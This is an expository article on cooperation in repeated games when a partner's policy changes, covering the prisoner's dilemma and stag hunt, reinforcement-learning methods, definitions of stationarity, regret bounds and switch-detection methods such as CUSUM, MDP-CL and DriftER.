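# Cooperating with partners whose policies change during interaction

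## Repeated games, learning agents and the assumption of a fixed partner

Agents that interact repeatedly, whether people, firms or computer programs, can cooperate by learning what to expect of each other. Researchers study this in game theory, which covers decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Many methods in both fields assume that the other party will keep following the same rule, and cooperation built on that assumption can fail when the rule changes.

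Suppose two firms each run a program that decides every day whether to share stock data with the other firm. Both programs share for a hundred days, then one withholds on day 101. The connection may have failed, or the program may be responding to something the other program did the day before. Its owners may have installed a new version overnight, or it may have learned over the hundred days that withholding gets better results. On day 101, a failed connection looks the same as a new version that will never share again, but overlooking the lapse is the right response only to the failed connection.

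An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its partner is any other agent in the interaction, whether their interests match or partly conflict. Much of the literature calls the partner an "opponent", even when it is a teammate. A game consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. In each round, the players choose their actions simultaneously. In a repeated game, they face the same choice round after round. An episode is a run of rounds after which the game returns to its starting state, though the agents may keep what they have learned. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history it may have seen. The best response to a partner's policy is the policy that earns the agent the highest payoff against it.

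### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the general form as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (5 here), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Work on the repeated game usually adds that R must be at least the average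 of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other, which here would average 2.5 each.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither has a reason to defect if the other cooperates, but a hunter who goes after the stag risks catching nothing if the other does not.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
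|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who hunts stag. But a hunter who doubts the partner may settle for the safe payoff of 2 from hunting hare, and two hunters who doubt each other can keep hunting hare indefinitely. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, because in each case each player's policy is a best response to the other's. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection.

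### Why repetition makes cooperation possible

In a repeated game, a player can base each action on what the partner did in earlier rounds. Four simple policies recur throughout the literature. Two of them, always cooperate and always defect, ignore the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects in every later round. The table below gives a player's payoffs against some of these policies over six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

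| Player's plan | Partner's policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect throughout | Always cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Cooperate throughout | Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Defect in round 3 only | Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Defect from round 3 on | Grim trigger | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
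| Defect throughout | Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

A player that cooperates unconditionally can be exploited. Making cooperation conditional on the partner's behavior can deter defection, provided enough rounds remain for the punishment to outweigh the gain. If both players know that round 6 is the last, defecting in that round raises a player's total payoff from 18 to 20, and no later round remains in which to punish it. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in round 5 cannot secure cooperation in round 6, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually assume that the game continues after each round with some probability δ, so that the players never know which round is last.

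Always cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worth 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), because the player gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, which agrees with the general threshold (T − R)/(T − P) in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021). With a tit-for-tat partner, the expected future must be longer, with δ at least 2/3, because the punishment is milder. A player can defect once for 5, get 0 in the next round and then return to mutual cooperation, while cooperating in both rounds is worth 3 + 3δ.

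None of this makes cooperation likely. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game. By the "folk theorem" of repeated games, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, for any fraction of rounds from none to all, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in exactly that fraction. A policy's payoff then depends heavily on the policies it plays against. Tit-for-tat won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the second against a field of 63 entrants who all knew the first one's results. In a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's rules, it came fourteenth out of fifty.

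Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to errors. If two tit-for-tat players each have a small chance of doing the opposite of what they intend, one slip sets off a long run of alternating retaliation. Over a long game, their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25 with these payoffs, the same as for two players choosing at random. A broken line on day 101 would set off the same retaliation between two tit-for-tat programs. More generous versions ignore some defections. Molander's formula for the share to ignore, min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}, gives one in three for these payoffs, although the encyclopedia entry that quotes it gives 25%.

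A tit-for-tat player that switches from cooperation to defection has changed its action but not its policy. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, class tit-for-tat and similar rules as stationary because they depend on past actions and not on time. The different kinds of policy change need separate treatment.

### How a learning agent decides

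The calculations so far assume that a player knows the partner's policy. A reinforcement-learning agent starts without that knowledge, and often without the payoff table. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy.

Value-based methods keep an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation, or state, s. Q-learning, the best-known of them, corrects the estimate after every step:

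Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The discount γ sets how much later rewards count, as δ does above. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Policy-gradient methods write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, instead of keeping a table of values. They shift the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, which makes actions that have turned out well more probable. Actor-critic methods learn both a policy and a value estimate, and use the estimate to guide changes to the policy.

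The theory behind these methods began with a single agent in a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends this to several agents, so the next state and each agent's reward depend on everyone's actions. A repeated game is the special case in which the same table of payoffs applies in every round.

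An agent in a repeated game can treat the recent past as its state. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) lets each agent see only the previous round's pair of actions. Five probabilities of cooperating then describe a whole policy: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible pairs. For tit-for-tat, the probability is 1 in the first round and after either pair in which the partner cooperated, and 0 otherwise.

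### Where the fixed partner enters

A Markov decision process has transition probabilities and rewards that stay the same over time. For an agent with a partner, the average reward from an action is

r̄(s, a) = Σ π(b | s) R(s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the partner's actions b, R is the payoff table and π(b | s) is the probability that the partner chooses b. The table can stay fixed for ever while r̄ moves, because π sits inside it. A single-agent method estimates r̄ and treats it as a property of the world. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) draws the same consequence for whole policies: an agent's expected return can change although neither its own policy nor the game has.

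The single-agent method is enough when the partner's policy is fixed, as long as the agent's state includes whatever part of the history the partner responds to. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, set a range of Q-learners against tit-for-tat, and all of them learned to play optimally. All of them had difficulty when the partner was another Q-learner. Those that remembered more past rounds, stored their estimates in a lookup table instead of a neural network and explored for longer did best.

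The stag hunt shows how much an agent can lose by wrongly assuming that its partner's policy is fixed. Suppose an agent has hunted stag with a reliable partner for 100 rounds and values each action at its average payoff so far, which is 5 for stag and 2 for hare. The partner then switches to hare for good. Hunting stag now yields 0, and after n more stag hunts its average is 500/(100 + n), which falls to 2 only when n reaches 150. The agent therefore earns nothing for 150 rounds, when hunting hare would have earned it 300. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for stag would have lost a tenth of its value each round and dropped below 2 after nine rounds.

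The slow agent is reasonably well designed for learning with a fixed partner. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, give the usual conditions on learning rates: their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite. A plain average satisfies both conditions. A constant rate violates the second, and its estimates keep fluctuating with chance events even when the partner's behavior is steady. So the schedule that lets an agent settle on the right answer with a fixed partner also makes it slow to adjust when the partner changes.

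Modelling the partner directly does not help by itself. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, counts how often the partner has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the partner's fixed policy, and plays the best response to it. In the stag hunt above, it would keep hunting stag for the same 150 rounds.

Problems also arise without an abrupt policy switch if both agents learn. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, an agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors makes paper the best response. As that agent learns to stop losing to paper, the best response changes, and the partner has to adapt. Independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment, does not account for this change. The proofs that single-agent methods converge no longer apply, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that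 independent learners may fail to converge, though they often do well enough in practice. They are also simple and need little computation, which partly explains why people still use them.

Learning agents have a worse record in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperative equilibria exist but self-interested learners seldom find them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that researchers who trained agents independently on the game at first saw continuous defection. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), however, proves that Q-learners training against themselves can move from constant defection to Pavlov, a cooperative policy that repeats its last action after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). The proof requires initial value estimates set well above their true level. With the payoffs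 used here, Pavlov is also not a best response to itself at any δ below 1, because a constant defector playing against it would alternate between 5 and 1, which averages the same 3 as cooperation but brings the 5 first.

*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) uses a small game to show another drawback of treating the partner as a fixed part of the environment.

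| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down pays the row player one more than Up whatever the partner does, so it is the better choice against any fixed pattern of Left and Right. But a partner who adapts to the row player will answer steady Down with Left, which gives the row player 2 a round, and steady Up with Right, which gives 3. The row player therefore earns more by playing Up steadily, even though Down appears better. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning cannot be separated from teaching when other agents are present.

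### Social dilemmas and shared rewards

How much this matters depends on whether the players' interests conflict. In a social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. In a shared-reward game, every player receives the same reward, and the only difficulty is coordination. For example, two robots carrying a table through a door succeed or fail together. Either can go first, but both must expect the same one to do so.

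Learning is still hard when agents share a reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents gathering resources for a joint score. If one walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, the score rises and the first agent wrongly learns that walking away was good. But because the score is shared, neither can gain from the other's mistake. A change in one agent's policy may disrupt their coordination, but both benefit from restoring it.

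In a social dilemma, a partner may have changed its policy because doing so raises its own reward. Defecting against a cooperator gives it 5 and the other player 0, and restoring cooperation may require removing the gain from defection. A method that works in a social dilemma can therefore fail in a game with a shared reward, and vice versa. Under a shared reward, adapting quickly to the partner's current behavior is attractive because whatever raises one player's reward raises the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect, and a partner can exploit an agent that it knows will adapt. Retaliation can sustain cooperation in the dilemma, but between robots that share a score it only lowers that score.

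Shoham and colleagues found the same divide in research up to 2006. Attempts to extend Q-learning to several agents had worked well in repeated games with a common payoff and in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but less well in stochastic games with other kinds of payoff.

The stag hunt belongs to neither class. The hunters' payoffs differ when they fail to coordinate, 0 for one and 2 for the other, but neither can gain by deserting a partner who hunts stag. Results from this game are more relevant to trust than to temptation. If the two programs with the stock data belonged to two warehouses of one company and worked towards a single profit figure, the only program sharing on day 101 would have no rival to punish, but it would still have to work out what had changed.

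## What counts as a change in a partner's policy

A partner has changed its policy if it would now respond differently to some history, even one that never occurs. A policy change may therefore have no effect on what the partner does. The partner's actions can also vary while its policy stays fixed, because a single policy can give different responses to different histories.

### Changed actions and changed policies

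Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates (C) in every round except round 5, when it defects (D). The table shows the actions of four partners that all start with tit-for-tat.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent** | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat throughout | C | C | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Switch to always cooperate in round 3 | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
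| Tit-for-tat, accidental defection in round 3 | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |
| Switch to always defect in round 3 | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D |

A partner that always plays tit-for-tat defects in round 6 only because the agent defected in round 5, so its policy has not changed.

The partner that switches to always cooperate reveals the change only in round 6, when it doesn't retaliate for the agent's defection in round 5. If the agent had cooperated in round 5, it would have seen no difference, so it has to defect to find out. By defecting in round 5 and cooperating in round 6, the agent loses 1 point if the partner still plays tit-for-tat (5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3) and gains 2 if the partner now always cooperates (5 + 3). A grim-trigger partner would respond to the same test by never cooperating again.

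In round 3, an accidental defection by a tit-for-tat partner looks exactly like a switch to constant defection. The agent can tell them apart in round 4, because a partner still playing tit-for-tat copies the agent's cooperation. This works only if the agent keeps cooperating after the defection. If the agent also played tit-for-tat, the partner's moves from round 3 on would be D, C, D, C, although neither policy had changed.

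Errors can also be part of a policy. If a partner plays tit-for-tat but defects by accident once in a hundred rounds, its policy is still fixed. It cooperates with probability 0.99 where tit-for-tat would cooperate with probability 1. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues make a similar distinction, borrowed from research on changing data streams, between lasting changes and outliers that require no adaptation.

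### Switches, drift, replacement and learning

Let π_t be the policy that the partner follows in round t. The partner is stationary if π_t is the same in every round. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) use the word more narrowly in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*. They call a strategy stationary only if it ignores the history, which excludes tit-for-tat. They point out that a method designed only for such partners must always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. With a tit-for-tat partner, it earns 1 a round when it could earn 3.

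A partner that switches has a piecewise constant policy. If it switches K times, the interaction divides into K + 1 stretches, each with one fixed policy. If the owners of a stock-sharing program replace it with a new version only once, K is 1.

Under drift, the policy may change in every round, but each change is at most a small ε. Formally, d(π_t, π_{t−1}) ≤ ε, where d is a distance between policies. One such distance adds up the absolute changes in the action probabilities in each situation and uses the largest sum. If a partner's probability of cooperating falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the distance is 0.04, because the probabilities of cooperating and defecting each change by 0.02. At this rate, a partner could go from always cooperating to always defecting in 50 rounds.

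A new partner may follow the same policy as the one it replaces, but it can still behave differently because it starts with an empty history. For example, a grim-trigger player that has seen one defection will never cooperate again, but a new grim-trigger player that replaces it will start by cooperating.

A learning partner updates its policy using a rule U that depends on its current policy and the interaction history h_t: π_{t+1} = U(π_t, h_t). This history includes the agent's actions, so the agent partly determines its partner's later policies. In contrast, a partner that switches policies at a fixed time does so regardless of the agent's actions.

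These descriptions can overlap. A policy-gradient learner with a small step size drifts. A Q-learner that always picks the action with the higher estimate can switch abruptly, because a tiny change in two nearly equal estimates can reverse their order.

### Whether a fixed learning rule is a fixed policy

A partner might cooperate with probability p and update it after every round by p ← p + α(x − p), where x is 1 if the agent cooperated and 0 if it defected. With α = 0.1, the partner looks like a learner, since ten defections in a row lower p from 1 to 0.35. With α = 1 and p starting at 1, it plays exactly tit-for-tat. If tit-for-tat has one fixed policy, it is hard to deny that the slow learner has one too. Powers and colleagues accept this consequence and treat learning rules as ordinary strategies of the repeated game. On that view, a partner with a fixed learning rule never changes its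 policy, however much p changes.

A second puzzle is whether a partner that chooses its policy at random each round is changing its policy. Suppose a partner in the stag hunt tosses a coin before every round to choose between always hunting stag and always hunting hare. It changes policy in about half of all rounds, but its play is indistinguishable from that of a partner with a single policy of hunting stag with probability one half in each round. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, describe the same puzzle for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. They propose a definition under which two processes that give an agent indistinguishable experiences are either both stationary or both non-stationary.

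The distinction affects how an agent should act. If the partner tosses its coin with a probability of 1% in each round and otherwise keeps its current policy, an agent that always hunts stag averages 2.5. An agent that copies the partner's last action averages about 3.49, close to the 3.5 it would get by knowing the next action in advance. If the partner tosses its coin every round, no agent can average more than 2.5, because the partner's last action doesn't help predict its next one.

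The partner with the 1% coin still follows one fixed probabilistic rule. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) notes a related conflict in terminology. In probability theory, a process is stationary if its joint distribution is the same at all times, so a process whose state keeps changing can still be stationary.

Whether a partner has changed therefore depends on the class of policies under consideration. If the class contains only policies that hunt stag with a constant probability, the 1% partner changes about once in 200 rounds, but if it includes rules for switching, the partner never changes. An agent that considers only constant probabilities will average over the partner's whole past and lose about a point a round. The cause of a change matters too. While a learning partner keeps the same rule U, an agent can learn how its actions affect the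 partner, and some agents choose their actions for that effect. If the owners install a different learning program, U changes and that knowledge is out of date.

### Why observation alone cannot settle the question

The case against reading changes directly from behavior has four steps.

1. A policy can depend on the whole history, including its length. This is how Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, defines a strategy, and the definition is standard.
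2. Take any partner that follows a simple policy A through round k and another simple policy B afterwards. There is then a single fixed policy that acts as A after histories shorter than k rounds and as B after all others.
3. This composite policy and the switching partner assign the same probability to every action after every history, so no experiment can distinguish them.
4. An agent has only ever seen a finite number of rounds, n. Many composite policies agree on all of them and disagree about round n + 1.

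An agent therefore cannot tell from the record alone whether its partner has changed or what the partner will do next. Powers and colleagues note that if partners can be arbitrarily complex, their past play may be uncorrelated with their future play.

In an example from Shoham and colleagues, whether a partner appears to change policy depends on what the learner assumes at the start. A Bayesian learner, which begins with probabilities for the partner's possible policies and revises them after each round, plays rock-paper-scissors. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to a partner that always chooses at random, and 2^−k, for every k above 1, to a partner that plays rock k times and then chooses at random. All of these policies are fixed, so when a long run of rock ends, the learner treats the change as the second phase of a fixed policy, though an onlooker would see a switch. After ten rocks in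 a row, the learner gives an eleventh a probability of only about one half, because its initial beliefs imply that the run should end soon.

Inference needs some restriction on the partner, and a common one limits its memory. Under a recall limit of R, the partner's action depends only on the last R rounds. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) distinguishes this from finite memory, which requires only that a machine with finitely many states could carry out the policy. Grim trigger needs just two states, but it can respond to a defection from a thousand rounds ago. Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, gave an algorithm that infers such a machine from the partner's behavior. Under their assumption, an agent can sometimes prove that its partner's policy has changed. For example, a deterministic machine needs 51 states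 to cooperate for 50 rounds with a constant cooperator and then defect for good. If an agent that always cooperates sees this behavior from a partner it knows has at most ten states, the partner's policy must have changed.

Another restriction concerns the learner's initial beliefs. Kang recounts a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer that a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the truth if those beliefs contain a "grain of truth" about how play will go, meaning that they don't rule out anything that could actually happen. The condition is demanding, and *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) shows that it can fail even for an agent that keeps a full distribution over a partner's unknown parameters. Later work, which Kang builds on, requires only accurate predictions along the history that the players actually produce. An agent could meet that standard and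 never notice that a tit-for-tat partner had become an unconditional cooperator, as long as both kept cooperating.

Allowing for change can make an agent's beliefs less accurate when its partner's policy is fixed. Suppose an agent considers two types of partner, one that always chooses action A and one that chooses A or B with equal probability. Standard Bayesian updating multiplies the probabilities that each type gives to the observed actions, so a single B rules out the first type permanently, even if the partner later switches to it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced a version in 2013 that adds the probabilities instead, so that the agent can recognize a changed type. But *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types in Multiagent Systems* (2019) shows that if the partner always chooses A, the two types' sums grow by 1 and 1/2 respectively each round, and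 the agent's belief in the correct type settles at 2/3 instead of 1.

Powers and colleagues make the restriction explicit by having the designer choose a target class of partners. With a partner from that class, the agent must come close to the best-response payoff. With any other partner, it must still get its security value, the most it can guarantee whatever the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is 1 a round. They measure success only after an initial period of exploration, because some mistakes are irreversible. In their example, the partner plays either grim trigger, which cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects for ever, or the opposite strategy, which cooperates until the agent first cooperates and then defects for ever. The agent must choose its first action before it knows which partner it has, and either choice makes one of the two defect for ever.

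### Five ways of dealing with change

The 2017 survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sorts the methods of its time by what they assume about the partner.

| Approach | Assumption or method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The partner's policy is fixed, as in fictitious play and Q-learning | The learned response is out of date if the partner changes |
| Forget | Recent rounds count for more than old ones | Learning can be slow, because the agent has no model of the partner |
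| Respond to a target | The partner belongs to a known class, for example one that moves between tit-for-tat and Pavlov | A policy outside the class leaves the agent with a poor response |
| Learn models | The partner moves between unknown policies, but seldom | The partner must keep each policy long enough for the agent to learn it |
| Reason about the other's reasoning | The partner has its own model of the agent | Computation is expensive, and most tests come from games played once |

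The survey presents these categories in order of increasing sophistication, but the order does not reflect how well the methods cope with change. Of the seven entries under reasoning about the other's reasoning, five assume a partner that does not adapt at all, and none allows for abrupt changes. Five of the seven entries under learning models do allow for them. The survey notes that some algorithms fit more than one category. The table describes the field as it stood before most of the work with deep neural networks.

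### How much change a learner can absorb

Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, asked how fast a partner can drift before an agent can no longer keep up. Their two agents share a reward and play T episodes. The agent knows the game, commits to a policy for each episode, and sees the partner's policy only when the episode is over. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

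R(T) = max_π Σ_t [η_t(π) − η_t(π_t)]

Here η_t(π) is the average reward that policy π would earn with the partner's policy in episode t, and π_t now stands for the agent's own policy. The agent's average shortfall per episode against that fixed policy goes to zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but not if it grows in proportion to T.

Suppose the partner's policy changes by at most order T^−a between episodes, measured by the same distance as in the drift example. Radanovic and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is then at most of order T^max(1 − 3a/7, 1/4). The algorithm learns only from the latest Γ episodes. Having limited evidence adds regret of order T·Γ^(−3/4), which shrinks as Γ grows, while using outdated evidence adds regret of order T^(1−a)·Γ, which increases with Γ. The two terms are equal when Γ is T^(4a/7), and each is then T^(1 − 3a/7).

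With a = 1, each change is at most of order 1/T, so the partner can move from one policy to its opposite about once in the whole interaction. Regret is then of order T^(4/7). Over 10,000 episodes, that is about 193 in total, or 0.02 per episode, before multiplying by a constant that can be large. At a = 7/4, the regret bound falls to order T^(1/4), and slower drift doesn't lower it further.

At a = 0, the partner can make changes of a constant size however long the interaction lasts. Radanovic and colleagues show that a fast algorithm with regret growing more slowly than T would then solve a version of the parity problem, in which a learner must find a hidden subset of bits from unreliable data. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast algorithm can do this. If they are right, a fast algorithm can achieve such regret only if a > 0. The bound also doesn't cover a partner that switches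 once and is otherwise fixed, because it depends on the largest single change. But the hardness proof relies on a partner that can keep making large changes, and an agent that detects a single switch can start learning again.

Low regret does not guarantee a good result, because even the best fixed policy may do badly with a partner whose policy changes. It can also be misleading if the partner responds to the agent. Radanovic and colleagues therefore add a condition that limits how much damage the partner's poor choices can do. Under this condition, low regret guarantees a fixed share of the best possible joint reward.

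The problem is worse when interests conflict. An agent that cooperates for 100 rounds with a tit-for-tat partner earns 300. Its regret is 200, because defecting against the same 100 cooperative actions would have earned 500. An agent that always defects against this partner earns 104 and has no regret. The calculation treats the partner's actions as fixed, although the partner would not have kept cooperating with a defector.

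Policy regret corrects this by comparing the agent's reward with what another policy would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start, including the partner's responses to it. The constant defector now has a regret of 196 relative to constant cooperation. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T if the partner's memory is unlimited, because the partner may keep responding forever to what the agent did in the first episode. Even if the partner's memory is limited, the number of episodes the agent needs can grow exponentially with episode length when the partner's way of responding can change arbitrarily between episodes.

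If the partner has limited memory, follows a fixed response rule and responds similarly to similar policies, a learner can achieve policy regret of order √T, even without a shared reward. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this rate to games in which the players see only part of the state, and to partners whose memory of earlier policies is unlimited but fades geometrically. This extension still excludes a grim-trigger partner that remembers a defection from one episode to the next, because its memory never fades.

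## Detecting that a partner has switched

An agent that notices a switch can stop relying on what it learned about its partner's old policy. Switches are hard to detect because even a reliable partner defects now and then. An agent that reacts to every surprise will raise false alarms, concluding that its partner has switched when the partner hasn't. Waiting for more evidence lengthens the detection delay, the number of rounds between the switch and the agent's recognition of it.

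### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page's cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, makes this trade explicit. Let p₀(a) be the probability of action a under the partner's old policy and p₁(a) its probability under the new one. After each action, the agent updates a running sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[p₁(a_t) / p₀(a_t)])

The logarithm is positive if the new policy makes the action more likely and negative if the old one does. The agent raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

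Suppose a partner cooperates in 95% of rounds and then switches to cooperating in 50%. A defection adds ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.303 to the sum, and a cooperation subtracts 0.642. If h is ln 100, or 4.605, the first six rounds after the switch might go like this:

| Round after the switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's action | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Sum | 0 | 2.303 | 1.661 | 3.963 | 3.321 | 5.624 |

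The alarm comes in round 6. The sum rises by an average of 0.83 a round after the switch, so the typical delay is about 4.605/0.83, or 5.5 rounds. Before the switch, the sum tends to fall by 0.49 a round and keeps returning to zero. Without the reset at zero, 100 rounds with the old policy would leave the sum near −49, and it would take about 60 rounds after the switch to get back to zero.

Two defections in a row trigger this alarm, and a partner that still cooperates 95% of the time will occasionally produce them. In this example, false alarms occur about once every 370 rounds. In general, the method guarantees only an average of at least e^h rounds between false alarms, which is 100 here. Raising h to ln 1,000 increases the guaranteed average to 1,000 rounds and adds only 2.8 rounds to the delay.

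The test needs both sets of probabilities. An agent can estimate p₀ from experience, but it often does not know what its partner will switch to. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) notes that such tests work well when a likelihood model is available or can be approximated, and are harder to apply when an agent has only a record of its rewards.

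### The price of delay and of false alarms

Suppose the partner in this example plays tit-for-tat with occasional errors before the switch, and afterwards cooperates half the time whatever the agent does. The agent should now defect, which earns 3 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma instead of the 1.5 from cooperating. It therefore loses about 8 points over a delay of 5.5 rounds.

A false alarm makes the agent defect against a partner that still retaliates. If the agent defects for ten rounds before discovering its mistake and cooperating again, it earns 14 points over eleven rounds, 19 fewer than the 33 it would have earned by cooperating (ignoring the partner's errors). With a grim-trigger partner and 50 rounds left, it would earn 54 instead of 150.

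If the tit-for-tat partner switches once in 1,000 rounds, an agent with a threshold of ln 100 loses about 60 points in total, more than 50 of them to false alarms. With a threshold of ln 1,000, it loses at most about 32. The agent should accept the longer detection delay here because its false alarms provoke retaliation. In a shared-reward game, the agents lose reward after a false alarm only until they coordinate again.

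### Detectors that learn the partner's policy during play

Most practical detectors do without p₁. MDP-CL, short for "MDP continuous learning", looks for differences between models that it has learned at different times. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016), in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, set out its steps:

1. The agent plays at random for a window of w rounds and counts how the partner responds in each situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a situation is the previous round's pair of actions. The counts give a Markov decision process in which the partner is part of the environment.
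2. The agent computes the best policy for this model and plays it.
3. It learns a second model from later rounds and compares the two at intervals of w rounds.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it discards both and returns to random play. Otherwise it keeps its policy.

The partner must therefore keep the same policy for at least one window of learning and another of comparison. Restarting also loses points. With a tit-for-tat partner, random play averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3, so a false alarm with a 25-round window loses the agent about 19 points before it has learned anything new.

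Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, object that nobody can know the best window length until the game is over. Their alternative, DriftER, learns a model as MDP-CL does, then predicts what will happen at every step and records whether it was right. It uses the Wilson score, a confidence interval, to adjust the error rate for the number of predictions. The adjusted rate should fall as evidence accumulates while the partner's policy is fixed. If it rises in at least m of the last n steps, DriftER registers a switch and starts learning again. Requiring several rises prevents a single odd action from triggering relearning.

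In Power TAC, a simulated energy market, DriftER and MDP-CL were each tested against a rival buyer that raised its price limit from 20 to 34 after 100 time slots. Over ten runs, DriftER took an average of 33.2 slots to detect the change, and MDP-CL took 85.0. Faster detection did not make DriftER more profitable. It earned 253 on average and MDP-CL earned 261, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. But the rival earned less against DriftER (229) than against MDP-CL (254).

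DriftER assumes that the partner keeps the same policy while DriftER learns, which took 25 slots in this test. *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017), a later version of the work, adds tests in the prisoner's dilemma and a proof that DriftER detects switches with high probability.

### Detectors that know the possible policies

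An agent can react faster if it already knows which policies its partner might use. In ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must work with unfamiliar teammates towards a common goal, many methods assign each teammate to one of several known types. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) notes that most of these methods assume the type never changes.

ConvCPD (convolutional change-point detection) calculates how probable the teammate's behavior at each point in time would be under each known type of teammate. These likelihoods form a kind of image, with types along one axis and time along the other. A convolutional neural network, a design widely used for image recognition, then searches the image for the pattern left by a change of type. A Bayesian belief would reduce the same record to a single current probability for each type. ConvCPD can only detect switches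 among known types, and a type that lasts for just a few steps leaves little trace in the image.

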